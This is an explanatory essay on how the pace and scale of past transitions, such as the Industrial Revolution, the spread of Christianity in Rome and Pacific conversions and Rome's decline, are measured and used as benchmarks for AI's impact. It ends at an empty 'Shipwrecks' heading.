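# Historical transitions as benchmarks for how fast technology changes societies

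## What these comparisons claim and how speed is measured

People who forecast the effects of a new technology often use the speed or size of a past transition as a benchmark for the change they expect. A transition is a lasting change in how most people in a society live, believe and work, or in who governs them. Common benchmarks include the adoption of farming, the spread of Christianity, the fall of the western Roman Empire, the Industrial Revolution, and the changes brought about by printing and electricity. Today most such comparisons concern artificial intelligence (AI).

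In September 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council that AI could resemble either "a new renaissance of creativity and discovery" or "a new industrial revolution of upheaval and disarray" (Stanciuc 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). He was asking for common international standards for testing AI models and assessing their risks. About two weeks later Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, replied in a Fortune commentary, *Sam Altman says we need another Renaissance* (2026), that Altman had the history backwards and the world should hope for another Industrial Revolution. Koopman pointed out that an English builder's daily wage bought less food in 1600 than in 1475, despite the great art produced in between. Around 1800 one in three English children died before the age of five, compared with about one in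 200 now.

In a conversation at Stanford published in June (McDowell, 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, estimated that advanced AI would have "10 times the impact" of the Industrial Revolution and happen "10 times faster", over a decade instead of a century. He multiplied the two figures to get "a hundred X".

### Four kinds of claim

These three men are making different kinds of claim. Someone who compares AI with a past transition may be talking about pace (how much of the transition happens per unit of time), scale (how different the society is afterward), the order of events, or who gains and who loses.

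Two invented biographies from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, help distinguish the pace of a transition from its scale. Thomas Avery, born in rural Georgia in 1865, grew up with a mule-drawn plough and a mother who cooked over an open fire. By his death in 1945 he had seen electric light, aeroplanes and the atomic bomb. Mary Gonzalez, who lived from 1945 to 2025, saw the civil-rights movement and the internet, but cars, public high schools and wage labour were around her all her life. Both lived 80 years, and by the institute's account the basic structure of life changed far more during Avery's lifetime, so the pace was higher too. The institute also imagines an English labourer, born in 1760 and dead by 1820, who heard of steam engines but went on digging ditches. A transition of enormous scale can be so slow that a person lives through its first decades with little change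 in daily routine.

Some comparisons also make claims about the order of events, which are easy to miss. Hassabis told Fortune (2026) that a ten-year shakeout would come before a "kind of new renaissance". Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, similarly claims that, as with industrialisation, workers are often displaced before there is any wide benefit. Often the speaker leaves the order unstated. The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, complains that people tend to choose historical parallels with bearable endings and not mention the endings. One such parallel is the nuclear arms race, which governments managed to contain. Tooze worries that this habit leads people to underestimate both the danger and the novelty of their situation. His complaint does not show that every benchmark misleads, but it is a good reason to ask what ending a speaker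 has in mind.

Koopman's main complaint in the Fortune dispute is about who gains, and the dispute has very little to do with speed. He contrasts Renaissance patrons, who used their power to build their own palaces and places of worship, with the two bicycle mechanics from Dayton who built the aeroplane. He fears that the rules Altman wants would turn the large AI companies and their regulators into the new patrons. The two men may disagree less about the facts than the headline suggests. Altman's "upheaval" fits the experience of people who lived through early industrialisation, while Koopman's figure for child deaths runs from 1800 to the present, so it includes all of twentieth-century medicine. Both descriptions hold if the upheaval came early and most of the gains came late, though neither man spells out that order.

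Altman has also drawn the opposite lesson from the same event. NE Herald's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman says AI will reshape jobs* reports that he told The Indian Express that people who panicked about jobs during the Industrial Revolution were "shockingly wrong", and that change would come more slowly than some predict. A listener therefore learns almost nothing from a benchmark's name until the speaker says which feature of it is supposed to recur. Some comparisons are hardly forecasts. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, likened the present to the dawn of the atomic age to argue that countries must regulate AI as they had to regulate the atom. This is policy advice that doesn't depend on how fast AI spreads.

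Most of what follows concerns pace and scale, since those are the claims that forecasters usually put numbers on.

### Levels of transformation

Calling a change "as big as the Industrial Revolution" is vague without a measure of size. In 2016 the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone objected in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that it was unclear what "comparable" meant. Meanwhile, other writers were using "transformative" for much smaller changes, such as those in how banks do business.

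Their repair begins with what all transformative changes have in common, which they call practical irreversibility: no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo the change. Beyond that, changes differ in breadth (how many areas of life they touch) and in extremity (how large they are for their time). This yields three levels:

- **Narrowly transformative.** The change is irreversible but falls mainly on one area of life. Nuclear weapons did this to warfare.
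- **Transformative.** The change reaches most important areas of life, and a rise in productivity across the economy is one sign of it. The precedents are general-purpose technologies, which people use across most of the economy and which prompt many further inventions. Electricity and the internal combustion engine are examples.
- **Radically transformative.** The change is large enough to bend the long-run measures of human progress, such as income and health, or to reverse trends that had looked permanent. Only farming and the Industrial Revolution qualify.

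Forecasters who don't specify the level of change they expect can misunderstand each other. One might expect AI to change warfare permanently within five years, while another expects it to change income and life expectancy as much as industrialisation did, yet both would call AI "transformative". An economy-wide jump in productivity would be good evidence that AI reaches the middle level, but it wouldn't show whether AI is comparable to electricity or to the Industrial Revolution. The level also determines which past speeds are relevant, because a forecaster who expects a change the size of electricity has no reason to use the speed of the transition to farming as a benchmark.

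One weakness of the scheme is that it treats breadth and extremity as rising together, a simplification Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone admit they made for convenience. It places nuclear weapons on its lowest level, although their effects, while narrow, were about as extreme as they could be. This hardly matters for forecasting incomes, but it matters a good deal for forecasting the risk of war.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also distinguish how much a technology changes society from how fast it does so. They think AI might match electricity's effects in much less time than electricity took, because it can be added to existing computer systems. They leave open whether smaller transformations must come before larger ones. Steam power had limited uses at first and later led to the Industrial Revolution, while nuclear weapons did not lead to a broader transformation, at least not directly.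 If a radical transformation could happen without smaller ones first, societies would not have those smaller ones as a warning.

### Measuring steady growth

The simplest measure of pace applies to a quantity that grows at a steady percentage rate, such as a population or an economy. Let r be the continuous growth rate, which means that growth compounds at every instant. After t years the quantity has multiplied by e^(rt). It has doubled when e^(rt) = 2, so

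doubling time = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.693 / r.

At 2% a year (r = 0.02), the doubling time is 34.7 years. *Human Population Dynamics Revisited with the Logistic Model* (Marchetti, Meyer and Ausubel, 1996) gives a rounded figure of 35 years for world population in the second half of the twentieth century. Economists like doubling times because they put very slow and very fast growth on one scale. Robin Hanson relies on them to divide economic history into "growth modes", long periods with one typical growth rate each.

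Published rates usually describe growth per period, as in the formula y₀(1 + g)^t in the University of Leicester's *Exponential and Logistic Growth*. The equivalent continuous rate is r = ln(1 + g). The difference between g and r is trivial at 2% but matters at 40% a year, where r is 0.336 and the quantity doubles in 2.1 years. Mistakenly using 0.40 as r gives 1.7 years. It is also easy to mistake the length of the period. The sociologist Rodney Stark's well-known 40% for early Christianity is growth per decade, which means a doubling time of about 21 years.

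By the same arithmetic, Hassabis's "hundred X" describes the average pace, since ten times the change in a tenth of the time is a hundred times as fast. The total change is still only ten times that of the Industrial Revolution, and "ten times" has no unit. If impact means income per person, British figures give a sense of scale. Income per person there grew by about 1.02% a year between 1850 and 1913, according to figures in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* (Clancy, 2026). A century at that rate multiplies income by 2.8, and fitting the same gain into a decade takes growth of about 11% a year. If ten times the impact means ten times the added income, growth has to run at about 34% a year. If it means ten successive multiplications by 2.8, income nearly triples every year and ends the decade more than 25,000 times higher. Hassabis presumably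 intends nothing so exact, but anyone who wants to plan around the figure has to choose between such readings.

### Measuring the spread of a practice

A belief or technology that spreads through a population cannot keep growing at a steady percentage, because it eventually runs out of new people to reach. Its share of the population tends to follow an S-shaped logistic curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the ceiling. The mathematics is simpler with odds, which are the share divided by one minus the share, so a share of 10% has odds of 1 to 9. On a logistic curve, the odds grow at a constant continuous rate r.

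The usual summary of speed is the 10-to-90 time, the time in which a practice goes from 10% to 90% of its final share. Measured against that final share, the odds rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, so

10-to-90 time = ln 81 / r ≈ 4.39 / r.

With r at 10% a year and a ceiling of 100%, the curve runs like this:

| Share | Odds | Years since 1% | Growth of the share, % a year | Percentage points added a year |
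|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 24 | 9.0 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 46 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 68 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 92 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Percentage growth is highest at the start, when almost nobody has taken up the practice. The number of people converting peaks at the midpoint, when percentage growth has fallen to half its initial rate. Two observers of the same curve could therefore disagree about whether the spread is speeding up or slowing down, even with correct figures.

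The gap gets wider when a practice starts from almost nothing. Suppose one person in 10,000 follows it and r is again 10% a year. At first the number of followers doubles about every seven years. After 50 years the share has grown almost 150-fold, but only to 1.5%, and a visitor might not notice the practice. The share takes 70 years from the start to reach 10% and another 44 to reach 90%. The speed of this transition can therefore be accurately described in at least three ways, as an initial doubling time of 7 years, a 10-to-90 time of 44 years, or 114 years from the starting point to near-completion. A forecaster who compares the doubling time of one transition with the total time of another will find a difference in speed that may not exist.

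For real curves, the measured duration also depends on the chosen start and end points. Marchetti and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to life expectancy at birth in Norway, which rose from 45 years in the mid-nineteenth century towards an estimated ceiling of 84. The 10-to-90 time of the gain is 113 years, centred on 1930, which puts r at about 3.9% a year. Starting at 1% of the gain instead of 10% would add about 60 years. Measuring from 15% to 85%, another common convention, would cut the 113 years to 89. The ceiling is also an estimate, and a higher one would push the 90% mark later. This is a modest source of error for a finished transition, but nobody knows the ceiling for one still under way, such as the adoption of AI, so its 10-to-90 time is partly a guess about where the curve will flatten.

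A rate from the past is informative about a new case only if the two cases are alike in the ways that matter. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster groups with the new one. Makrehchi puts AI in three reference classes, grouping it with nuclear technology for its risks, with the Industrial Revolution for its effects on work, and with personal computers, the internet and mobile phones for the way it spreads. These precedents moved at very different speeds, so forecasters disagree about pace largely because they choose different ones.

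It also matters whether a technology is a substitute or a complement. A substitute replaces an existing input such as human labour, as the power loom replaced the hand weaver. A complement makes that input more useful, as a spreadsheet does for an accountant. Most new technologies also need complements of their own. For AI, Makrehchi lists data, computing power and the redesign of organisations, and adoption can stay near the bottom of its curve for years while people put these in place.

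## Measuring how fast Christianity spread in the Roman Empire

Christians made up no more than about 1% of the Roman Empire's population for about two centuries, then grew to half of it in roughly another century and a half. These figures come from a model because no surviving Roman census recorded religion. The case is useful for learning how to measure a transition because the calculation is short and historians dispute almost all of its inputs.

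### A start, an end and a rate

Rodney Stark's *The Rise of Christianity* (1996) estimates Christianity's growth from two figures, 1,000 Christians in AD 40 and 6 million in 300. The 6 million is about a tenth of the empire's population, which historians usually put at 50 to 60 million. In the opening chapter, *Conversion and Christian Growth*, Stark explains that he did not take his starting figure from the Acts of the Apostles because he treats its numbers as rhetoric. Acts gives 120 believers soon after the crucifixion, then 5,000, then many thousands in Jerusalem alone, a city of perhaps 20,000 people. Stark compares these numbers to a Toronto magazine's claim in 1984 that the city had 10,000 Hare Krishna members, when researchers who checked found 80.

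From AD 40 to 300 is 26 decades, so the continuous growth rate is

r = ln(6,000,000 / 1,000) / 26 ≈ 0.335 per decade.

That is Stark's 40% a decade (e^0.335 ≈ 1.40), with its doubling time of 21 years.

Stark asked whether Christianity must have grown through mass conversions, which Acts describes and most later historians assumed. Growth of 40% a decade would not have required them, because a congregation of 100 would need a net gain of only three or four members a year. According to *Book Review*, an Astral Codex Ten essay on Stark's book, the Mormon church grew at the same rate between 1880 and 1980.

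Even large errors in the two assumed numbers change the estimated growth rate only moderately. A start of 10,000 Christians instead of 1,000 lowers the rate to 28% a decade and lengthens the doubling time to 28 years, while a start of 100 raises the rate to 53%. The end figure matters less because its plausible range is narrower. With 3 million Christians in the year 300, the rate is 36% a decade, and with 12 million it is 44%. The effect of these errors is limited because the calculation spreads them over 26 decades of compounding. Over three decades, a tenfold error in the starting number would make the result useless.

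The New Testament scholar Bart Ehrman, in *Playing with the Numbers of Christians*, disputes Stark's starting point. Ehrman begins with about 20 followers of Jesus in AD 30 and ends with 6 million Christians in 312, the year of the emperor Constantine's conversion, which requires growth of 56% a decade. Doubling the starting group to 40 lowers this only to just under 53%. Sim (2005) gives some support for a small start, arguing in *How many Jews became Christians in the first century?* that the movement probably never had more than 1,000 Jewish members at once during the first century. Since nearly all Christians in AD 40 were Jews, 10,000 looks far too high for that date.

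Ehrman also finds the match with the Mormons a little convenient, and he has a point, because it would have disappeared if Stark had started with 20 people or 10,000. The Mormon case shows that a religion can keep up such growth for a century, which is all Stark's argument against mass conversion needs. But it is weak evidence that early Christianity actually grew at 40%, particularly since Stark picked a successful religion, and most new religions don't succeed.

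A larger problem is that many different growth paths could fit the same two estimates. In *Christian Number and Its Implications* (1998), Keith Hopkins, a historian of the ancient world, used the same growth curve as Stark, treating it as an arbitrary but useful baseline for comparison. The curve gives about 7,400 Christians in AD 100, 210,000 in 200 and 1.1 million in 250. Hopkins warned that real growth may have been faster early on, faster later, or uneven throughout.

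Adolf von Harnack and Stark roughly agree on how many Christians there were in 312, but they disagree almost fourfold about the number in 250. Harnack, who collected the ancient testimony more thoroughly than anyone, guessed that Christians rose from 7% to 10% of the empire between those years, which implies a doubling time of about 120 years. Stark's doubling time is 21 years, and Hopkins's line puts Christians at under 2% of the empire in 250. Stark can cite the theologian Origen, who conceded around 250 that Christians were still only a few of the population, but Hopkins thinks such remarks express attitudes and carry little information about numbers. Around AD 200, the Christian writer Tertullian boasted that Christians were almost a majority in every city. Hopkins's line puts them at 0.35% of the empire at that time, and even if all of them had lived in the eastern cities, Rome or Carthage,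 they would have made up about one in thirty of the people there.

Hopkins also doubts that "Christian" was a clear category. Polytheists often turned to unfamiliar gods in a crisis, so a church leader could count someone as a member who came to a few meetings but kept sacrificing at the temple. A stricter definition lowers the estimated number of Christians, but it changes the growth rate only if the share of loosely attached members changed over time. That share may well have changed once being a Christian became an advantage.

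### Why the rate could not last

If the number of Christians had kept growing by 40% a decade, it would have reached 32 million by 350, passed the empire's entire population of some 60 million in about 369, and reached about 170 million by 400. Stark's rate can therefore describe only the early part of the transition.

On a logistic curve, the same rate applies to the odds, the ratio of Christians to non-Christians. The odds start at 1 to 9 in the year 300 and reach 1 to 1, or half the population, after ln 9 / 0.335 ≈ 6.6 decades, in about 366. By 400 they have multiplied by e^3.35, or 28.5, to about 3.2 to 1, which is a share of 76%. The share takes 4.39 / 0.335 ≈ 13.1 decades to rise from 10% to 90%, so it reaches 90% in about 431.

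This calculation assumes that r stayed the same after 300 and that everyone would eventually convert. Historians' figures for 400 tend to be lower than the 76% it gives. The Astral Codex Ten review has 40 million Christians by then, or two thirds of 60 million. Ehrman, in *The Triumph of Christianity*, puts the share at about half. Keeping the 10% in 300 and fitting a new curve to each estimate gives these results:

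| Share in 400 | r per decade | Half the empire by | Share in 380 | 10-to-90 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76% (rate unchanged) | 0.335 | 366 | 62% | 131 years |
| 67% (40 million) | 0.289 | 376 | 53% | 152 years |
| 50% (Ehrman) | 0.220 | 400 | 39% | 200 years |

A disagreement about one date therefore changes the 10-to-90 time from 131 years to 200. Ehrman's estimate also implies that the odds grew about a third more slowly in the fourth century than they did before 300 at Stark's rate, even though nearly every emperor after 312 favoured the church.

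Uneven geography may explain part of the slowdown. Harnack estimated that almost half of Asia Minor was Christian just before Constantine's reign, while the share in Gaul was negligible. Adding together regions at different stages produces a flatter curve than any of them followed, so an average for a large and varied population can make a transition look slower than it was for the people going through it. Suppose that half the empire's people lived in provinces that reached the midpoint 60 years before the rest, and that r was 0.335 everywhere. The 10-to-90 time would be 131 years in each half but 154 years for the whole empire.

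### Counting names on papyrus

The best evidence on the number of Christians comes from Egypt, where the dry climate preserved tax lists, contracts and letters full of personal names. Bagnall (1982), in *Religious Conversion and Onomastic Change*, used the proportion of recognisably Christian names to estimate what share of Egyptians were Christian. The estimated share rose early and fast, reaching 90% by the end of the fourth century.

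For a while the result seemed a striking confirmation of Stark's guess, which he had made without knowing of Bagnall's work. In *Easter, Early Christians, and Cliodynamics*, Turchin describes fitting a logistic-type curve to the Egyptian data and finding it very close to Stark's. He then added a German historian's list of pagan and Christian office-holders between 324 and 455, and these points fell near the same curve. Turchin calls this a genuine prediction. The second test is weaker than he suggests, because the later office-holders served under Christian emperors, which gave ambitious officials reasons to convert that farmers didn't have.

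The Egyptian series is also very noisy. *Christianization of Egypt* (2009), a blog discussion of Bagnall's figures, gives the Christian share as 2.4% in one year, 13.5% in the next and 10.5% three years later. Egyptians cannot have converted and lapsed that fast, so the jumps must come mostly from which documents happen to survive.

*How Christian was Fourth Century Egypt?* (Depauw and Clarysse 2013) repeated the exercise with a far larger collection of names and found slower growth. Dosoo's *Magical Names* reports this result both as Egypt becoming Christian in the mid-fifth century and as just under half of Egyptians already being Christian in the late 350s. These are hard to reconcile, but both hold if the share rose very slowly after 350, or if the later date refers to something closer to complete conversion. The estimate for the 350s is close to the figure of about 43% that the unchanged-rate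 curve gives for the whole empire. But Egypt's share doesn't establish the empire's, and Egypt may well have been ahead of the western provinces.

Even a perfect count of names would not give the number of Christians, because parents choose names, and a name reflects their religion more than its bearer's. If names record the religion of 30 years earlier, a population that is half Christian looks 27% Christian on the unchanged-rate curve. Many Christians also kept traditional names. Dosoo cites a household at Kellis, an oasis town, whose letters show that its 36 members were practising Manichaeans, a religious group that partly identified as Christian. Only six had recognisably Christian names, and five of those six belonged to one of the household's two families. Researchers try to correct for Christians without Christian names by multiplying the count. One study of magical texts multiplies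 it by 1.5, but that would raise the Kellis figure only from 17% to 25%.

In *Onomastic Statistics and the Christianization of Egypt* (2014), David Frankfurter accepts that the slower curve improves on Bagnall's but questions what any such curve measures. He argues that Egyptian Christianity was so ambiguous that researchers must define "being Christian" before they can count Christians. A naming curve is probably best read as a measure of the spread of Christian culture, which may have preceded committed belief in some families and followed it in others.

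### Why people converted

Stark's main explanation is that people convert through friends and relatives. It also accounts for the S-shape. If Christians make converts among the people they know, the number of conversions depends on how many Christians there are and on how many non-Christians remain for them to persuade. With s as the Christian share, the share changes at the rate

ds/dt = r · s · (1 − s),

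which is the equation of the logistic curve.

Stark took the idea that conversion spreads through personal ties from fieldwork on the Unification Church, a Korean religious movement whose first missionary reached the United States in 1959. Her first convert was her landlady, followed by two of the landlady's friends, then the friends' husbands and the husbands' co-workers. When Stark arrived to study the group, it had never attracted a stranger. Mormon records show a similar pattern. About one door-knock in a thousand leads to a conversion, compared with half of first meetings in the home of a Mormon friend or relative.

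This is probably the best supported of Stark's mechanisms, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. Stark later acknowledged that the original study had collected far too little data on people who spent time with the group but never joined, so he could not test the explanation properly. The Mormon comparison also has a selection problem, because someone who agrees to meet missionaries at a friend's house is already more receptive than a stranger whose door they knock on. None of these data come from the ancient world. Ehrman describes Stark's book as highly controversial and poorly received by scholars.

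Stark's second mechanism is fertility. He argues that Christians raised more children than pagans because they rejected abortion and infanticide and expected husbands to be faithful. Births alone could produce growth of 40% a decade only if Christians had nearly three times as many surviving children as pagans per 30-year generation. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer doubts that the difference was large. The empire's population held steady or grew slowly, so pagans as a whole must have been replacing themselves, which at Roman death rates took four to six births per woman. Stark's evidence of childlessness comes mainly from the urban elite. If Christians raised 20% more children to adulthood than pagans, births would add 0.06 per decade to the continuous growth rate, less than a fifth of the required 0.335.

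The third mechanism concerns women. University of Washington Magazine's *UW professor hailed for his ‘masterpiece of historical sociology’* summarises Stark's argument that the city of Rome had 131 men for every 100 women, that Christian communities had a surplus of women, and that pagan men who married Christian women often converted. Stark's evidence for the surplus includes a third-century inventory of church property that lists 82 women's tunics and 16 men's, but a single inventory of clothes is a poor sample of a whole religion. In his letter to the Romans, another of Stark's sources, Paul greets nearly equal numbers of men and women.

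The historian Michele Salzman has better data, though for a different group. Her database covers 400 Roman aristocrats of the fourth century, according to *Book Review*. She finds few mixed marriages, few wives who converted their husbands, and as many male converts as female, or slightly more. This is strong evidence against the idea that women led the conversion of the aristocracy. It is weaker evidence about second-century shopkeepers, for whom nobody has comparable records. Any general lesson about how beliefs spread should leave out the argument about women.

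Constantine converted in 312, and the empire granted Christians legal toleration the following year. In 380 Theodosius declared Christianity the only legitimate religion. Stark and Turchin see imperial favour as more a result of growth than its cause. In their view, Christians had become numerous enough for emperors to want their support, and the fourth-century surge fits a logistic curve, which is steepest near its midpoint. But on that same curve only 14% of the population was Christian in 312, so the large majority of conversions happened under emperors who rewarded them. A steady r doesn't show that the cause stayed the same. Conversion through friends may have been meeting more resistance just as official favour began to compensate, which could have kept the curve smooth.

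The law of 380 is even harder to interpret. If 62% of the empire was Christian by then, Theodosius was imposing the majority's religion on a minority. If Ehrman's estimate for 400 is right, the share in 380 was nearer 39%, and the law came well before Christians were a majority. Historians cannot decide between these readings without a better estimate of the Christian share, so the case is weak evidence either that governments follow social change or that they drive it.

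### Choosing where the transition ends

The dates so far give several possible answers to how long Christianity took to prevail. All of these start from AD 40:

| End point | Date | Years taken |
|---|---|---|
| Legal toleration | 313 | 273 |
| Half the empire's population | 366 to 400 | 326 to 360 |
| Only legitimate religion | 380 | 340 |
| 90% of the population | 431 to 500 | 391 to 460 |
| Conversion of Europe's last pagan state, Lithuania | 1387 | 1,347 |

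The longest duration is almost five times the shortest. Legal toleration is a convenient end point because it has an exact date, but only roughly one person in seven was Christian by then. The 90% mark better fits the definition of a transition, but its date is much less certain. The western empire had also collapsed as a state by 500, so the later date refers to the people of its former territory. The last row covers a different population. Lithuania was never Roman, and the figure combines the speed of conversion within a society with the time missionaries and armies took to reach new ones.

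Everyday use of the old rituals, especially in the countryside, has no clear end date. Preachers from Syria to Gaul were still scolding their congregations about amulets in the sixth century. Dosoo describes an eighth-century Egyptian charm that opens with two Christian crosses and tells a story about the gods Horus and Isis. Its copyist had evidently trained in a Christian setting and may have seen no contradiction. A forecaster who counts the transition as over only when old rituals disappear would have to date its end at least three centuries after the legal change, and would still be guessing what the rituals meant to the people who used them.

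### Faster conversions in the Pacific

Rome is a single, badly documented case. In 2018 Joseph Watts and colleagues published a study of 70 Austronesian societies, a family of related cultures spread from Madagascar across Southeast Asia to the Pacific islands. Missionaries reached these societies recently enough to leave records. According to the economics blog post *The spread of Christianity in Austronesian societies* (2019), the researchers used the conversion of half the population as the end point for every society, and the conversions they studied took place between 1668 and 1950.

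Pacific societies took about 30 years on average to become half Christian, according to Church Times' *Christianity in Pacific analysed* (2018). On Kapingamarangi, an atoll in Micronesia, missionaries arrived after a famine and the whole population converted within a year. Among the Kwaio of the Solomon Islands, reaching half took about 65 years, and several missionaries died. Around a third of the Kwaio still keep their earlier beliefs, so half the population was about three quarters of the share that eventually converted. The slowest society in the study took 205 years to reach half, according to Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *How Do Religious Ideologies Spread?* (2018).

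The team tested three explanations for these differences. Population size was the strongest predictor, and larger societies converted more slowly. Societies with more political organisation converted faster, which fits accounts of missionaries trying to win over chiefs first. Social inequality made no reliable difference, contrary to the theory that Christianity spread because its message of equality appealed to the poor. Neighbouring and related cultures tend to resemble one another, so treating the 70 societies as independent cases could produce false patterns. The researchers corrected for this using a family tree of languages and the distances between societies, but the correction had little effect.

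Rome took about 330 years to reach the same end point, eleven times the Pacific average. Watts and colleagues suggest that the same simple process, in which people convert as those around them do, may help explain the spread in both places. Population size alone cannot account for the gap, at least in the logistic model, where the time needed grows only with the logarithm of the population. Starting from one convert and with the same r, a population of 60 million takes about twice as long to become half Christian as one of 5,000. Conversion must therefore also have been much faster in the Pacific. For the smaller population to become half Christian in 30 years, r has to be about 0.28 a year, more than eight times Stark's rate for Rome.

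One likely reason is that the islanders were dealing with outsiders who had ships, trade goods and colonial governments behind them. Quentin Atkinson, who co-wrote the study, acknowledged in RNZ's *How Christianity spread rapidly across the Pacific* that it is hard to separate the spread of Christianity from colonisation. He also said that conversions became faster over time, perhaps because more of the later missionaries were Pacific islanders. Rome's Christians had no such backing from powerful outsiders for their first three centuries. The Pacific average is therefore the better benchmark for a belief that arrives from outside with powerful sponsors, and the Roman figure is better for one that has to grow from a small group under indifferent or hostile rulers.

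## Measuring decline in the fall of the western Roman Empire

The western Roman Empire took anywhere from a few decades to more than five centuries to fall, depending on what a historian measures. Historians have many measures of the decline, from the size of the capital to the amount of lead in Greenland's ice, whereas for the spread of Christianity they argue over one poorly documented quantity. The Roman measures fell at different times and at very different speeds. Silver smelting collapsed soon after AD 165, but ships were still carrying North African tableware around the Mediterranean in the 600s.

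### The usual dates

| Date | Event | What it dates |
|---|---|---|
| 376 | Goths fleeing the Huns cross the Danube with the emperor's permission | The entry of an armed people whom no later government could remove |
| 410 | Goths under Alaric sack the city of Rome | A blow to prestige |
| 476 | The general Odoacer deposes the last emperor in Italy | The end of an office |
| 1453 | The Ottomans take Constantinople | The end of the eastern empire |

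In ACOUP's *Rome*, a series of essays on his blog, the military historian Bret Devereaux starts his account in 378, when Gothic refugees destroyed an imperial army at Adrianople. The Goths had entered the empire in 376 and rebelled after local officials mistreated them. They fought as a united people because the government had let them keep their own leaders instead of absorbing them among its subjects and soldiers. People in 378 could see that the defeat was a military disaster, but the Goths' entry two years earlier can be recognized as a turning point only in hindsight.

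The sack of Rome in 410 is easy to overrate. The western court had moved to Milan in 286 and to Ravenna in 402, and Alaric, who led the sack, was a former Roman commander who mainly wanted supplies and recognition from the emperor. Salzman, in *The Falls of Rome*, judges that the sack was a significant psychological blow but did limited physical damage. The deposition of the western emperor in 476 was also quiet. Odoacer let the deposed boy retire to a country estate, offered to accept the eastern emperor's authority, and struck gold coins in that emperor's name.

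The fall of the western empire took 100 years if counted from 376 to 476, or 66 years if counted from 410. If East and West are treated as one state, the fall ended in 1453, 1,077 years after 376. These figures measure only the time between events, and ordinary life might have changed a great deal or very little in between.

### Territory and the population of the capital

The loss of territory is easier to date than other indicators of decline. In 395 western emperors governed the whole of the West, at least in name, and by 476 they held little beyond Italy. In regional estimates for AD 164 that Devereaux reproduces, the historian Bruce Frier put the population of the western regions listed at about 36 million, including 7.6 million in Italy. If the regional proportions were the same between 395 and 476, the share of westerners under the emperor's rule fell to about a fifth in those 81 years,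 halving every 36 years on average.

Historians can date most of the empire's territorial losses to within a year or two; the Vandals, for example, captured Carthage in 439. They have more trouble deciding what counts as a loss. Roman governments settled Goths and others as *foederati*, allies who kept their own kings and armies on Roman land. A province under such a king was Roman in some years and independent in others. Territory also measures only the decline of the state. Life may have been otherwise unchanged for a farmer who began paying taxes to a Gothic king instead of an emperor.

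The population of the city of Rome fell at a similar average rate. Hendrik Dey, in *The Making of Medieval Rome* (2021), estimates that it dropped from over half a million around 410 to about 50,000 by the mid-sixth century. A tenfold fall in 140 years means the population halved about every 42 years.

Nobody counted these people, however. Twine (1992), in *The City in Decline*, describes three ways to estimate their number: multiplying the city's area by a likely density, scaling up from the number of people who received free grain, and multiplying a fourth-century count of buildings by household size. Estimates for the second century range from 250,000 to 2 million. The area method gives the lowest figures because the walls enclosed less than 14 square kilometres, so a population of one million inside them would have meant a density of over 70,000 people per square kilometre.

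Twine's figure for Rome also shows how easy it is to miscalculate a rate of decline. He reports that the city shrank by about 5% a decade between the fourth and sixth centuries, much like London between 1938 and 1988. But a city that loses 5% of its people every decade still has 36% of them after two centuries, and by Twine's own figures Rome fell from slightly under a million people to 30,000, or about 3%. He seems to have divided the total loss evenly over 20 decades. Compounded, the loss is about 16% a decade, roughly three times the London figure.

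The average halving time of 42 years may also obscure a sudden collapse. Byzantine and Gothic armies fought over Italy in the mid-sixth century, and Rome changed hands five times. By one estimate that Twine cites, these wars reduced the city's population by 90%. If 30,000 people were left, about 300,000 lived there when the wars began. On these figures, Rome lost perhaps two fifths of its population in the 120 years after 410, then nine tenths of the remainder in under 30 years. The decline was therefore much slower than the average at first and much faster during the wars.

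Kool (2007), in *Just Another Changing City?*, is sceptical of a rapid early decline in Rome. The case for one rests mainly on records of free rations, which fell sharply between 400 and 550, and Kool finds little other evidence for it. Rations are a doubtful measure of population because a government short of grain may cut them before anyone leaves. Physical remains, by contrast, can hide a decline. Other Italian cities built new walls that were shorter than the old ones, but Rome kept its full 19-kilometre circuit even though people lived on less than a tenth of the city's original land by the end of the sixth century.

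Even a perfect count of Rome's population would mostly measure the state's ability to feed a capital. Rome depended on food and tax revenue from elsewhere, much of it from North Africa, so its population could collapse while life in a Spanish village changed little.

### Pottery and buildings

Pottery is a better guide to ordinary households. Broken pottery doesn't rot, and archaeologists can often trace a fragment to the workshop that made it. Potters at La Graufesenque in southern France sold tableware as far away as Scotland, Libya and the Atlantic coast of Portugal, and some imported pottery reached people well below the elite. Such fragments spread over a wide area are evidence of cheap transport and customers with money to spend.

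Archaeologists also count settlements by surveying large areas, often on foot, and using the pottery fragments they find to date when people lived at each site. Devereaux reports that across most of the West the number of sites fell, often by half or more, from the late third or fourth century onward. In one survey near Rome, it fell by three quarters. The decline came later in North Africa, while in Syria the number of sites rose. Errors in the dating are closer to a century than a decade.

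The site count exaggerates the loss of people because poorer people leave less behind. A sixth-century thatched wooden house with few pots is much harder to find than a second-century villa with a tiled roof. If surveyors found every Roman site but only half of the later ones, a 50% fall in the number of sites would look like a 75% fall. The missing tiles and pots are evidence of lower living standards, so a site count mixes the decline in living standards with the decline in population.

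Pottery exports can also continue after the fall of the state whose prosperity they are used to measure. Exports of African Red Slip, a glossy tableware from what is now Tunisia, took off around AD 90. Wilson (2011), in *Developments in Mediterranean shipping and maritime trade*, reports that they continued under Vandal rule and ended only with the Arab conquest of North Africa in the late seventh century. Their volume had been shrinking for some time by then, but dating the end of Mediterranean trade by the last exports would put it two centuries after the last western emperor.

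### Shipwrecks

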